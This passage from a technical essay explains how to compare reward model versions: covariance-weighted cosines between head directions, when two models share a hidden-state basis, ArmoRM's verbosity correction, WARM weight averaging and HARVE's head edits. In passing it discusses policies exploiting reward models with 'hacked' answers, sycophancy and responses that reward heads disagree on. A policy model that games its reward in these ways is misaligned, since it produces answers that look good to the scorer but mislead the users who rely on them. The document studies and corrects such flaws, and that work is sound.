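The resulting ranking differed considerably from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork's V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B came last, despite its high score on that benchmark, and agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%. The case studies suggest some reasons. Several models preferred short answers when the question called for a detailed one, or applied the same standard to technical and literary texts.

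Two changes would make the method more suitable for comparing versions. Dividing scores by their standard deviation within prompts is safer than rescaling them to the range from 0 to 1, where a single extreme score can squeeze all of a model's other scores together. The formula can also select pairs on which both models score the same response higher but one does so by a much larger gap. To find real reversals, the developer should consider only pairs that the versions order differently, and rank them by the smaller of the two gaps. At least one version must be wrong on each of these pairs, and the ranking puts first the pairs on which both versions have a large gap.

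Such a search can only find exploits that appear in its pool of responses, so the pool should include responses from the trained policies and each version's best-of-n picks, as well as ordinary responses.

Pairs chosen because the versions disagree on them don't show how common disagreement is. In the example with the shuffled top tenth, the versions order 99.5% of pairs alike, but about 50 of every 10,000 pairs would be reversed, and a search for disagreement would return only those. The 24.9% figure is also not an estimate of that model's accuracy on typical responses. To measure a rate, the developer needs a random sample. As a compromise, the developer can give pairs with a large discrepancy a higher but known chance of selection, then weight each selected pair by the inverse of its chance.

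## What does the cosine between two reward directions in one model tell us?

When two heads read the same hidden states, their weight vectors use the same coordinates, so it makes sense to subtract them or measure the angle between them. Unlike a comparison of scores, this doesn't depend on which responses the developer chooses. But even within one model, the cosine can badly mislead us about how similarly the heads score responses, because it depends only on the weights, while the similarity of the scores also depends on how the hidden states vary.

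### From weights to scores

Let h̃ be a response's hidden state minus the mean hidden state of all responses to the same prompt. A head with direction w₁ then gives the centred score w₁·h̃, since the constant b has cancelled. For two heads, the average product of the centred scores is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_1\cdot\tilde h)(w_2\cdot\tilde h)\big] = w_1^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde h\,\tilde h^\top\big]\,w_2 = w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2$$

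Here Σ is the within-prompt covariance matrix of the hidden states. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates among responses to the same prompt, and its other entries are the covariances between coordinates. Setting w₂ = w₁ gives the variance of the first head's scores, so the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top\Sigma\,w_1\;\cdot\;w_2^\top\Sigma\,w_2}}$$

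This is the covariance-weighted cosine. It equals the within-prompt correlation exactly, whatever the distribution of the hidden states.

If Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the multiple cancels and the formula becomes the ordinary cosine. For any other Σ, the two measures differ for some pair of directions. Suppose they agreed for every pair. The axes of two different coordinates i and j are perpendicular, so the covariance Σᵢⱼ would have to be 0. The sum and difference of these axes are also perpendicular, so Σᵢᵢ − Σⱼⱼ would have to be 0. All coordinates would then be uncorrelated and have the same variance, which makes Σ a multiple of the identity. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), which concerns tests for bias in word embeddings, gives the same condition for trusting a cosine and warns that high-variance directions otherwise dominate it.

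The developer can compute ρ without computing Σ. If each row of a matrix H holds one centred hidden state, Hw₁ and Hw₂ are the two lists of centred scores, and ρ is their correlation. For 4,000 responses and 4,096 coordinates, H takes about 66 megabytes in 32-bit format. Once H is stored, the developer can compare another head with one matrix multiplication, without rerunning the backbone.

### Two examples

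Suppose Σ = diag(100, 1), so the two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances 100 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. But the covariance of their scores is 100 − 1 = 99 and each score has variance 101, so the correlation is 99/101 = 0.98. The correlation is high because the directions differ only in the sign of the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first. If the scores are normally distributed, the two directions rank 94% of response pairs the same way.

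Now suppose Σ = diag(0.01, 1), and take the directions (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101 ≈ 0.98, but the covariance of their scores is 0.01 · 100 − 1 = 0, so the correlation is 0. The cosine is high because both directions have a large weight on the first coordinate. That coordinate varies so little that it adds only as much variance to each head's scores as the second coordinate, where the weights have opposite signs, so the two contributions to the covariance cancel.

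When the coordinates are uncorrelated, as here, multiplying each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation is enough to correct the cosine. In the first example this turns the directions into (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose plain cosine is 0.98. The coordinates of real hidden states are correlated, so the full correction needs all of Σ, but differences in scale alone can distort the plain cosine a lot. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that for one model the cosines between safety directions in raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99, depending on the part of the data used. A few coordinates with very large values dominated these cosines, so the paper compares directions after dividing the activations by their standard deviations.

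Retrained heads can easily resemble the first example. In plain gradient descent, each step changes w by a multiple of h_c − h_r, the difference between the hidden states of a chosen and a rejected response. Along any direction in which these differences are always zero, w keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. Suppose two heads trained from different seeds share the same learned part, and each also keeps a random part as long as the learned part. If the two random parts are perpendicular to each other and to the learned part, the cosine between the heads is 0.5, although they give identical centred scores to every response like those in the training data.

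A low cosine together with a high correlation can still be a useful warning that the two heads may disagree on unusual responses. In the first example, a response with centred hidden state (0, 30) would score 30 under one head and −30 under the other, while a typical score is about 10 from the mean. No ordinary sample would contain such a response, because it lies 30 standard deviations out along the second coordinate, but a policy might learn to write one.

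### How large a cosine can arise by chance?

In high-dimensional spaces, random directions are almost perpendicular. In d dimensions, the squared cosines between a random direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. By that standard, a cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero and looks like clear evidence of a relationship.

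This baseline is too lenient for directions that come from activations. A mean difference, meaning the average hidden state of one group of examples minus that of another, lies mostly where the hidden states vary most, and so does the learned part of a head. If the hidden states vary in only a few dimensions, unrelated directions have far fewer ways to differ. Let σᵢ² be the variances along the principal axes of Σ, and define the effective number of dimensions as

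$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

The effective dimension, d_eff = (∑σᵢ²)²/∑σᵢ⁴, where σᵢ² is the variance along principal axis i, equals k if k axes have the same variance and the others have none. For two independent random vectors with covariance Σ, the dot product has variance ∑σᵢ⁴ and each squared length averages ∑σᵢ², so their cosine has a standard deviation of roughly 1/√d_eff. With 50 effective dimensions this is 0.14, about nine times the usual baseline, so a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable. The correlation between the scores of two random heads has the same spread.

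Uncentred hidden states are even more alike. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random hidden states in the layers it examined, because the states occupy a narrow cone. Subtracting the hidden states of two responses to the same prompt removes what all the states share, but the variance still differs across directions.

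A permutation test gives a better baseline. For a mean difference computed from pairs, the developer swaps the two members of each pair with probability one half, recomputes the direction and takes its cosine with the other direction. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of cosines that random labels produce. Two versions of the same head are trained for the same task, so the relevant comparison is again the retraining baseline rather than chance. Here, that baseline is the correlation between two heads trained on the same frozen backbone with different seeds.

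### Directions that read and directions that displace

A head computes its output from a hidden state, as does a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that detects a concept such as sentiment. Other directions represent changes to a hidden state. A developer can add a steering vector v to the hidden state to change the model's behaviour, and a mean difference describes how the hidden state moves when a concept changes.

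Displacements and reward heads change in opposite ways when the units of the hidden states change. If the first coordinate of every hidden state is multiplied by 10, a displacement's first entry must also be multiplied by 10 to describe the same movement, while a head's first weight must be divided by 10 to give the same score. The two kinds of direction therefore need different versions of the cosine.

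| Directions compared | Product to use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads or probes | w₁ᵀΣw₂ | Whether the two scores rise and fall together |
| Two mean differences or steering vectors | v₁ᵀΣ⁻¹v₂ | Whether the two movements are similar relative to the normal spread of the states |
| A head and a displacement | w·v | How much the displacement changes the score |

Each of the first two products becomes a cosine when divided by the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's length is the square root of its product with itself under the same definition. With Σ = diag(100, 1), the displacements (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a plain cosine of 0.98. Measured in standard deviations, they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their inverse-covariance cosine is 0. The plain cosine is high only because both displacements include the same one-standard-deviation move along the first coordinate, which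 has the larger scale.

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a whitened cosine, which corrects for uneven variance in this way, to compare two mean differences in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One direction ran from incorrect to correct reasoning, and the other from complying with harmful requests to refusing them. The cosine was consistently negative in the middle and late layers, with an average size of about 0.13. The 1/√d baseline is about 0.02 for these models' 2,048 and 3,584 dimensions, and whitening makes it more reasonable than usual. The connection therefore seems real but weak, and Zhu and colleagues say that most of the change from reasoning training lies outside the safety direction.

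The inverse of Σ is harder to estimate than Σ itself. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, Σ has no inverse, so researchers first add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. The larger this multiple, the closer the result is to the plain cosine, so anyone who reports an inverse-covariance cosine should also report the multiple. Comparing two heads doesn't require an inverse, so there is no multiple to choose.

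A probe and a mean difference for the same concept can point in very different directions. The best linear probe for two normally distributed classes with the same covariance is Σ⁻¹v, where v is the difference between their means and Σ is the covariance within each class. With Σ = diag(100, 1) and v = (10, 1), the probe is (0.1, 1), and its cosine with v is 0.20. The probe gives the first coordinate little weight because that coordinate varies so much within each class.

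*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe a filter and the mean difference a pattern, terms from a 2014 neuroimaging paper by Haufe and colleagues. Multiplying the filter by the covariance gives the pattern, up to scale. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built the steering directions in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* from class means instead of probe weights.

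The difference also matters in practice. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a series of directions running from a covariance-adjusted probe to the mean difference. It measured how well each one detected truthfulness or sentiment in three language models, and how strongly it steered the model at a fixed side effect on unrelated text. Steering favoured directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. These were ordinary language models, but the algebra is the same for a reward head.

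For reward models, the pattern Σw also describes the effect of training on a head w. If the hidden states of responses to each prompt are normally distributed with covariance Σ, training to the optimum with a KL penalty of strength β shifts their mean by Σw/β and leaves Σ unchanged. Training on a head w₁ therefore moves the mean along Σw₁ rather than along w₁, and changes the average score under a second head w₂ by w₂ᵀΣw₁/β, which is the numerator of the correlation divided by β. In the example with perpendicular heads, training on (1, 1) moves the mean along (100, 1), which raises the average score under (1, −1) by 99/β and under (1, 1) by 101/β.

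### Quality directions and concepts in two reward models

Nadaf used plain cosines to test whether different aspects of quality conflict inside a reward model. The library averages the differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses for each aspect (helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity), then computes the cosine between each pair of averages. The cosines ranged from 0.534 to 0.917 in the Skywork model and from 0.341 to 0.954 in ArmoRM.

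The library classifies two directions as aligned if their cosine is above 0.5, orthogonal if it is between −0.2 and 0.2, and in conflict if it is below −0.3. Neither model had any orthogonal or conflicting pairs by these cut-offs, but the cut-offs ignore how the hidden states vary. The quality directions are displacements, so a few high-variance coordinates could make them all look similar, as in the example with (10, 1) and (10, −1). The library also applies the same cut-offs to ArmoRM's 19 heads, which are reading directions and need Σ instead of its inverse. The cosines therefore don't show whether the aspects conflict. To find out whether two aspects move the model's score in opposite directions, the developer needs w·v for each aspect, which is the effect of its displacement on the score.

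Nadaf's analysis of six concepts comes close to this. The library computes each concept's direction as a normalised mean difference and reports its cosine with w. It then adds multiples of the direction to the hidden state and measures the slope, which is the change in score per unit moved along the direction.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Slope / cosine | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Slope / cosine |
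|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.085 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.079 |

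By default, the library adds the direction at the last layer, where a linear head responds in a straight line to any direction, even a random one. The straight-line response in Skywork is therefore weak evidence that the agreement concept is locally a linear direction, though Nadaf takes it as a strong sign. Adding a unit vector v raises the score by w·v, which is the length of w times the cosine between w and v. The ratio of slope to cosine should therefore be the same for every concept. In Skywork it varies by less than 5%, so the slopes contain little information beyond what is already in the cosines. The small variation may come from the final normalisation, which the library leaves out of the cosine but keeps when it computes scores.

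In ArmoRM the ratio varies more than twofold, probably because the cosine uses the mean of the 19 heads, while the actual score weights them differently for each prompt. ArmoRM's slopes are about 1% as large as Skywork's, but so are its scores. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses on helpfulness pairs is 6.4 in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. Divided by this gap, the slopes are 0.11 to 0.16 in Skywork and 0.04 to 0.10 in absolute value in ArmoRM, so the two models differ much less after scaling.

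Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so it is also odd that both have positive cosines of similar size with w in Skywork. Perhaps the positive examples for all six concepts share some other feature that the model rewards. A mean difference includes every feature that differs on average between two groups of examples, not just the one the developer named it after.

Normalising the mean difference discards its length, which indicates how much the concept changes a typical response. Without normalisation, the product has a simple meaning:

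$$w\cdot(\bar h_+ - \bar h_-) = \text{mean score of positive examples} - \text{mean score of negative examples}$$

Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the scores within prompts gives an effect size that can be compared between models. Computing it doesn't require hidden states or a shared basis, so a developer can use it to check whether a new version rewards verbosity more than the old one.

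### ArmoRM's nineteen heads

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, which has 19 linear heads on the frozen backbone of an existing Bradley–Terry reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues saved the hidden states once, then fitted the heads on a CPU to human and machine ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Because the backbone was frozen, ArmoRM's heads share a basis with each other and with the original model's head.

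Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives' scores were highly correlated with verbosity, so mixing them with positive weights would have produced a model that favours long answers. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score,

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

and chose λᵢ to make the correlation between the adjusted score and verbosity zero on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses. They used Spearman's rank correlation, for which λᵢ has no simple formula. With the Pearson correlation within prompts, and with w_v for the verbosity head, the right choice would be

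$$\lambda_i = \frac{w_i^\top\Sigma\,w_v}{w_v^\top\Sigma\,w_v}$$

This makes the two heads perpendicular in the covariance-weighted sense. Making them perpendicular in the ordinary sense could fail completely. For example, if Σ = diag(100, 1), the quality head is (1, 1) and the verbosity head is (1, −1), the ordinary method would change nothing, because the heads are already perpendicular, and their scores would still have a correlation of 0.98. The covariance-weighted method gives λ = 0.98 and a new quality head of about (0.02, 1.98), whose scores are uncorrelated with the verbosity scores. The new quality scores have 4% of the original variance, because verbosity accounted for the rest.

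The correction holds only for responses like those used to choose λ, so the correlation with verbosity may return once a policy trains on the adjusted scores.

For any one prompt, ArmoRM's final score is linear in h, because the weights that mix the adjusted heads depend only on the prompt. The direction w(x) therefore changes from prompt to prompt. Nadaf's substitute for a single direction is the mean of the 19 heads, which ignores both these weights and the verbosity correction. One can check such a substitute by computing the within-prompt correlation between its scores and the model's actual output.

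### Versions that differ only in an edited head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edited the heads of eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters and left the backbones unchanged, so each new version has exactly the same basis as the old one. The edits were meant to stop the models from preferring "hacked" answers, which resemble good answers in length and style but contain one flaw, such as an invented legal source or a missing caveat.

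For each of the three or four types of flaw that a model handled worst, the researchers collected the training pairs on which the model preferred the hacked answer. They averaged the differences in hidden state, hacked minus good, and normalised the result to get a direction v. They then removed the part of w that lies in the space spanned by these directions:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

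where P projects onto that space and α sets the strength. Since Pv = v, the effect of the displacement v on the score changes from w·v to (1 − α)w·v. At α = 1 the head no longer responds to v. The researchers chose values from 1.10 to 2.50, all of which reverse the effect. In RM-Mistral, with α = 2.50, the edited head penalises each displacement 1.5 times as strongly as the original head rewarded it.

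On held-out pairs with the targeted flaws, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 preferred the good answer 65.9% of the time before the edit and 84.4% after it, compared with 73.6% after the better of two fine-tuning runs. On pairs with other flaws, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.6%. Across the eight models, accuracy on the other flaws rose in five and fell in three, by at most 1.9 percentage points.

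The reported cosines make it possible to estimate how far the edit turned this model's head. If c is the cosine between w and its projection onto the removed space, then

$$\cos(w, w_{\text{new}}) = \frac{1-\alpha c^2}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha c^2+\alpha^2c^2}}$$

The Skywork head had cosines of 0.35, 0.20, 0.38 and 0.23 with its four hacking directions, and α was 1.10. The cosine between the old and new heads is therefore at most 0.91, and it is 0.75 if the four directions are perpendicular to each other. The model's accuracy on other flaws fell by only 1.6 points, so the two heads may give highly correlated scores on ordinary responses despite the angle between them, although similar accuracy doesn't prove it. Checking this would take one pass of the shared backbone over a sample of responses.

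Liu and colleagues also report that the average cosine between w and the hacking directions was −0.05 when they used all training pairs and 0.24 when they used only the pairs that had fooled the model. They conclude that the fooled pairs better isolate what the model rewards, but this selection would raise the cosine even if the differences were random. A pair fools the model exactly when w·(h_hacked − h_good) is positive, so the average difference over fooled pairs must have a positive cosine with w. The improvement on held-out pairs is much better evidence that the directions are useful, especially since some were computed from only three pairs.

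They draw a similar inference from another test, which splits each hacking direction into a part that reflects general style and a remainder. On average, accuracy on the targeted flaws changed by −0.8 points when only the style part was removed, 5.3 points when only the remainder was removed, and 16.7 points when the full direction was removed. The researchers attribute the larger effect of full removal to interactions between the parts. But the head is linear, so for a single hacking direction the two partial reductions in w·v add up to the full one. Full removal can still change accuracy by more than the two partial removals combined, because a misjudged pair counts as correct only once its score gap changes sign, and each partial reduction alone may be too small to change it.

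*One Bias After Another* uses an equivalent edit. It removes a mean-difference direction p from the hidden state before the head reads it, and for a unit vector p

$$w\cdot\big(h - (p\cdot h)\,p\big) = \big(w - (p\cdot w)\,p\big)\cdot h$$

so changing the hidden state has the same effect as changing the head. This reduced the five reward models' biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. Sycophancy and the preference for particular models' writing styles resisted it, probably because they depend on context in ways that no single direction captures. If a new head has a cosine of zero with a sycophancy direction, the model may therefore still reward sycophancy.

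## Why does the cosine fail across models, and when is the basis shared?

When two reward heads share a backbone, the plain cosine between their weights can mislead, but weighting it by the covariance of the hidden states corrects it. This correction may not be available for heads on different backbones, because their weights can refer to different coordinates. The cosine can then take any value, however similar the two models' scores are.

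### Identical scores with a cosine of zero

Take a reward model with hidden state h and direction w, choose any invertible matrix A, and define

$$h' = A\,h, \qquad w' = A^{-\top} w$$

where A^{-⊤} is the inverse of A's transpose. The new score is

$$w'\cdot h' + b = w^\top A^{-1} A\,h + b = w\cdot h + b$$

so every text keeps its score. Now let A be a rotation by 90 degrees in two dimensions, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x). For a rotation the inverse transpose is the rotation itself, so w turns the same way as h. The earlier toy model had w = (3, 4), b = −9 and two responses with hidden states (1, 2) and (2, 1). After the rotation, w′ is (−4, 3) and the hidden states are (−2, 1) and (−1, 2). The scores are 8 + 3 − 9 = 2 and 4 + 6 − 9 = 1, exactly as before. But the dot product of the old and new directions is −12 + 12 = 0, so their cosine is 0.

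A rotation by any other angle θ would give a cosine of cos θ, so the cosine can take any value from −1 to 1 while the correlation between the old and new scores stays at 1. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude more generally that if a quantity changes when a model is rewritten without changing its function, it is a property of the chosen parameters and not of the model.

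Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this freedom to choose coordinates a gauge freedom, a term from physics. Cain inserted invertible matrices into small trained image classifiers and applied the inverse to the final layer. The predictions stayed the same, but in a network for handwritten digits the cosines between hidden states changed by 0.13 on average. In a network for photographs, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others gave about 37% of the images a new nearest neighbour.

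A pure rotation changed none of these cosines, because rotating both vectors in a model together preserves the angle between them. But two models can have different rotations, in which case the angle between a vector from one and a vector from the other doesn't measure their similarity.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed for recommender systems, in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, that stretching is a problem even within one model. These systems learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying a coordinate by 10 in every user vector and dividing it by 10 in every item vector changes no prediction, but it changes the cosines between items. Under one common training objective, all such rescalings are equally good solutions. If the vectors have as many dimensions as there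 are items, one of these rescalings makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

A second objective penalises the size of the user vectors and item vectors separately, much as weight decay does. It fixes the scaling and leaves only the rotation free. This makes cosines unique within one model, but not between two separately trained models.

### Which changes a transformer permits

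The matrix A can't be arbitrary if the rewritten model must keep the transformer architecture. Each token has a vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Before a layer processes this vector, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale.

Rotations are permitted once these scales are out of the way. *QuaRot* (2024) explains why: a rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising. The learned scales would break this, but one can multiply them into the weights of the next layer and set them to 1. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the argument for the layers themselves. Write a layer as F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is any nonlinear operation,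 and let Q be a rotation. Replacing W_in by W_inQᵀ and W_out by QW_out gives

$$F'(Qx) = Q\,W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,x) = Q\,F(x)$$

The new layer undoes the rotation before the nonlinear step and reapplies it afterwards. *ARO* (2026) points out that the same rotation must apply to the embeddings, all layers and the output head. In a reward model, the output head is w.

Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates and so treats one direction, (1, 1, …, 1), differently from the others. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to move this subtraction into the neighbouring weights, after which rotations work as before. Attention heads have additional symmetries, which the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists. For example, one can transform the query weights by an invertible matrix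 and change the key weights to compensate. Such changes cancel inside the attention head, so they do not affect h or w.

The rescaling that Steck and colleagues describe also occurs in reward models, where the head takes h as input. Doubling one learned scale in the final normalisation and halving the matching entry of w leaves every score unchanged. A developer can remove this ambiguity by multiplying each entry of w by its learned scale and dividing the corresponding entry of h by the same number, but this does not remove the rotation.

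QuaRot rotates language models so that their activations have fewer extreme values and fit into 4-bit numbers. If a developer applies only a random rotation to a reward model with 4,096-dimensional hidden states, the cosine between the old and new directions will be within a few hundredths of 0, although both versions compute the same rewards.

### What training does to the axes

Training might still favour certain axes, so that separately trained models end up with similar ones. The most likely cause is Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. Adam scales each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so its behaviour depends on the coordinate system, unlike that of plain gradient descent. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam performs worse after some random rotations of the parameters. According to *From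 Attention to Activation* (2024), Adam also causes the few coordinates with huge values that are typical of transformers. A variant of Adam that computes its gradient averages in a rotated basis almost eliminated them.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured how similar the axes of different language models are. They ran 627 sentences through each model and matched every coordinate of one model to the coordinate of another that correlated with it most strongly. On held-out sentences, the matched coordinates correlated at 0.27 on average. After a random rotation of one model's axes the figure was 0.25. The drop was small, but it appeared in all twelve pairs of models. Two Pythia models with the same architecture and different seeds reached 0.30, and rotation lowered their figure by a similar amount. The best rotation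 that de Varda and colleagues could find gave a much stronger match than the original axes.

This regularity doesn't make the cosine valid across models. The method pairs each coordinate with its best match in the other model, ignoring the sign of the correlation. Renumbering one model's coordinates would leave the method's result unchanged but make the cosine meaningless, because the cosine compares coordinates that have the same number.

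### From a frozen backbone to different widths

Two heads on the same frozen backbone, such as those of ArmoRM or *HARVE*, share a basis exactly. The backbones must have identical weights, so a pair belongs to the next case if one backbone has even a small trained adapter.

Two fine-tunes of one checkpoint, such as reruns with a new seed or Meta's RM_240923 and RM_241229, probably share approximately the same basis. Both backbones start with the same coordinates, fine-tuning usually makes small changes, and nothing in the loss favors rotating everything. One could therefore object that the rotation argument is irrelevant here, since nobody rotates a model between versions. In response to a similar objection, Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's geometry is a fact about that model, but say a researcher has to show that it is stable across seeds and training runs before attributing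 it to anything more general.

Models with the same architecture but different pretraining don't share a basis. The clearest evidence comes from *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026), which studied small language models with the same architecture, each trained on a single language with its own vocabulary. For each pair of languages, the researchers tried to match about 1,000 held-out sentences to their translations using only the hidden states. Without any change of coordinates, the nearest hidden state in the other model belonged to the correct translation 0.2% of the time, which is close to guessing. After a rotation fitted on other sentences, this rose to 88.7%. The two models had represented the sentences in similar ways but in different coordinates.

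The lack of a shared basis is easy to miss when two models have the same width. The Skywork V2 reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B both have 4,096-dimensional hidden states, so a program will compute a cosine between their directions without warning. The same problem arises when comparing Eisenstein and colleagues' T5 reward models that have different pretraining seeds.

The cosine is undefined if the models' widths differ. The two reward models in *CRISP*, for instance, have hidden states with 1,024 and 2,560 entries. Truncating the longer vector or padding the shorter one with zeros would produce a number, but it would depend on the arbitrary order of the coordinates. Models of different widths can still compute the same function. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* describes how to widen a model without changing its output, by replacing the rotation with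 a rectangular matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1. The toy direction (3, 4) could become (3, 4, 0) or any rotation of it in three dimensions.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

Evidence that fine-tunes of one checkpoint stay compatible comes from merging them. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one language model and averaged their corresponding weights to get a single reward model. This would fail badly if the models had different bases. For example, if the second model were the first with the sign of every hidden-state and head coordinate flipped, the two would give identical scores, but their heads would average to the zero vector.

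The reward models were small versions of Google's PaLM, trained to judge summaries. Ramé and colleagues mixed the weights of two models in various proportions and tested the results on 92,000 pairs of summaries from policies that hadn't supplied the training data. The mixtures were at least as accurate as the two models' accuracies would predict. This held for models that saw the data in different orders, were trained with different learning rates, or started from different points of the same supervised fine-tuning run.

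A short calculation shows what this implies about the heads. If the averaged backbone produces roughly the average of the two hidden states, the score of the merged model is (leaving out the constant)

$$\frac{w_1+w_2}{2}\cdot\frac{h_1+h_2}{2} = \frac14\big(w_1\cdot h_1 + w_2\cdot h_2 + w_1\cdot h_2 + w_2\cdot h_1\big)$$

With two models, half of the terms combine one model's head with the other's backbone. With six models, 30 of the 36 terms are mixed in this way. If the two mixed terms in the two-model case were independent noise with the same spread as the other two terms, and the two models agreed perfectly, the merged score would correlate with the models' own scores at only about 0.82, and accuracy would have dropped visibly.

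Ramé and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels and found that averaging the reward models' weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than averaging their scores did. Their theoretical explanation involves the same cross terms. In their simplified model, a feature that each run learns with probability p gets weight p if one averages scores, but p² if one averages weights, because both the head and the backbone must have learned it. Features that only a few runs learn, such as memorised errors, therefore count for less when weights are averaged. The derivation assumes that the runs share a basis, meaning that a given feature occupies the same coordinates in every run. A policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model, as judged by a larger language model.

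Two details limit how far this result applies to ordinary retraining. First, averaging depends on the shared pretraining and fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. Second, all the runs in WARM started from the same kind of head, which had first been fitted on the frozen backbone. Many reward models instead start from a random head, which Ramé and colleagues avoided because it distorts the backbone's features during fine-tuning.

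### When each version starts from its own random head

Two versions of a reward model can start from the same checkpoint, share nearly all their coordinates and give similar scores, yet have almost perpendicular reward directions. The argument below gives a reason to expect this, but no measurement of how often it happens.

The gradient of the score with respect to the hidden state h is the head's weight vector w. To widen the gap between a chosen and a rejected response, training therefore pushes the chosen response's hidden state along w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction. If w hardly moves, the backbone learns to represent quality along the head's random initial direction. A second version with a different random head learns to represent quality along that head's direction instead. The two heads start out nearly perpendicular and stay that way if neither moves much.

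Published training settings show how little a head can move. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI summarisation project and initialised the head as that project did. They drew each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√(d+1), where d is the number of entries in h, so the whole head has a norm of about 1. For their 1-billion-parameter model, d is 2,048, so the standard deviation is about 0.022.

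Training then ran for about 1,450 steps with Adam. The learning rate started at 0.000003 and declined on a cosine schedule, so its average was about half that. Adam typically changes a weight by no more than the learning rate in each step, so even a weight that moved in the same direction at every step would have changed by only about 0.0022, a tenth of its typical starting size. The head could therefore turn by at most about 6 degrees. Two heads that start perpendicular would end with a cosine of at most about 0.2, even if both versions learned identical preferences.

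The cosine can also be high when two models disagree. Suppose two runs start from the same random head and train on the same data, but the second run has every label reversed. Each head turns by at most 6 degrees during training, so the cosine between them is still at least 0.98. The models nevertheless have opposite preferences, because almost all of the difference between them is in their backbones.

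Other recipes let the head move further from its starting values. The learning rates in *CRISP* were three to seven times as high, and training went through the data twice. The starting values also matter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) recommends starting an added value head, which also maps a hidden state to one number, with small random weights or zeros. A head of zeros initially passes no gradient to the backbone, so the head moves first, towards the difference between chosen and rejected hidden states. If two versions start with zero heads on the same checkpoint and train on similar data, their heads should first move in similar directions.

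Research on classifiers supports the mechanism. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (Ren, Bae and colleagues, 2023) reports that a starting head that leaves more room to improve accuracy and loss makes the features move further during fine-tuning. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head* (2022) likewise reports that most random heads send chaotic gradients into the backbone and change its features a lot.

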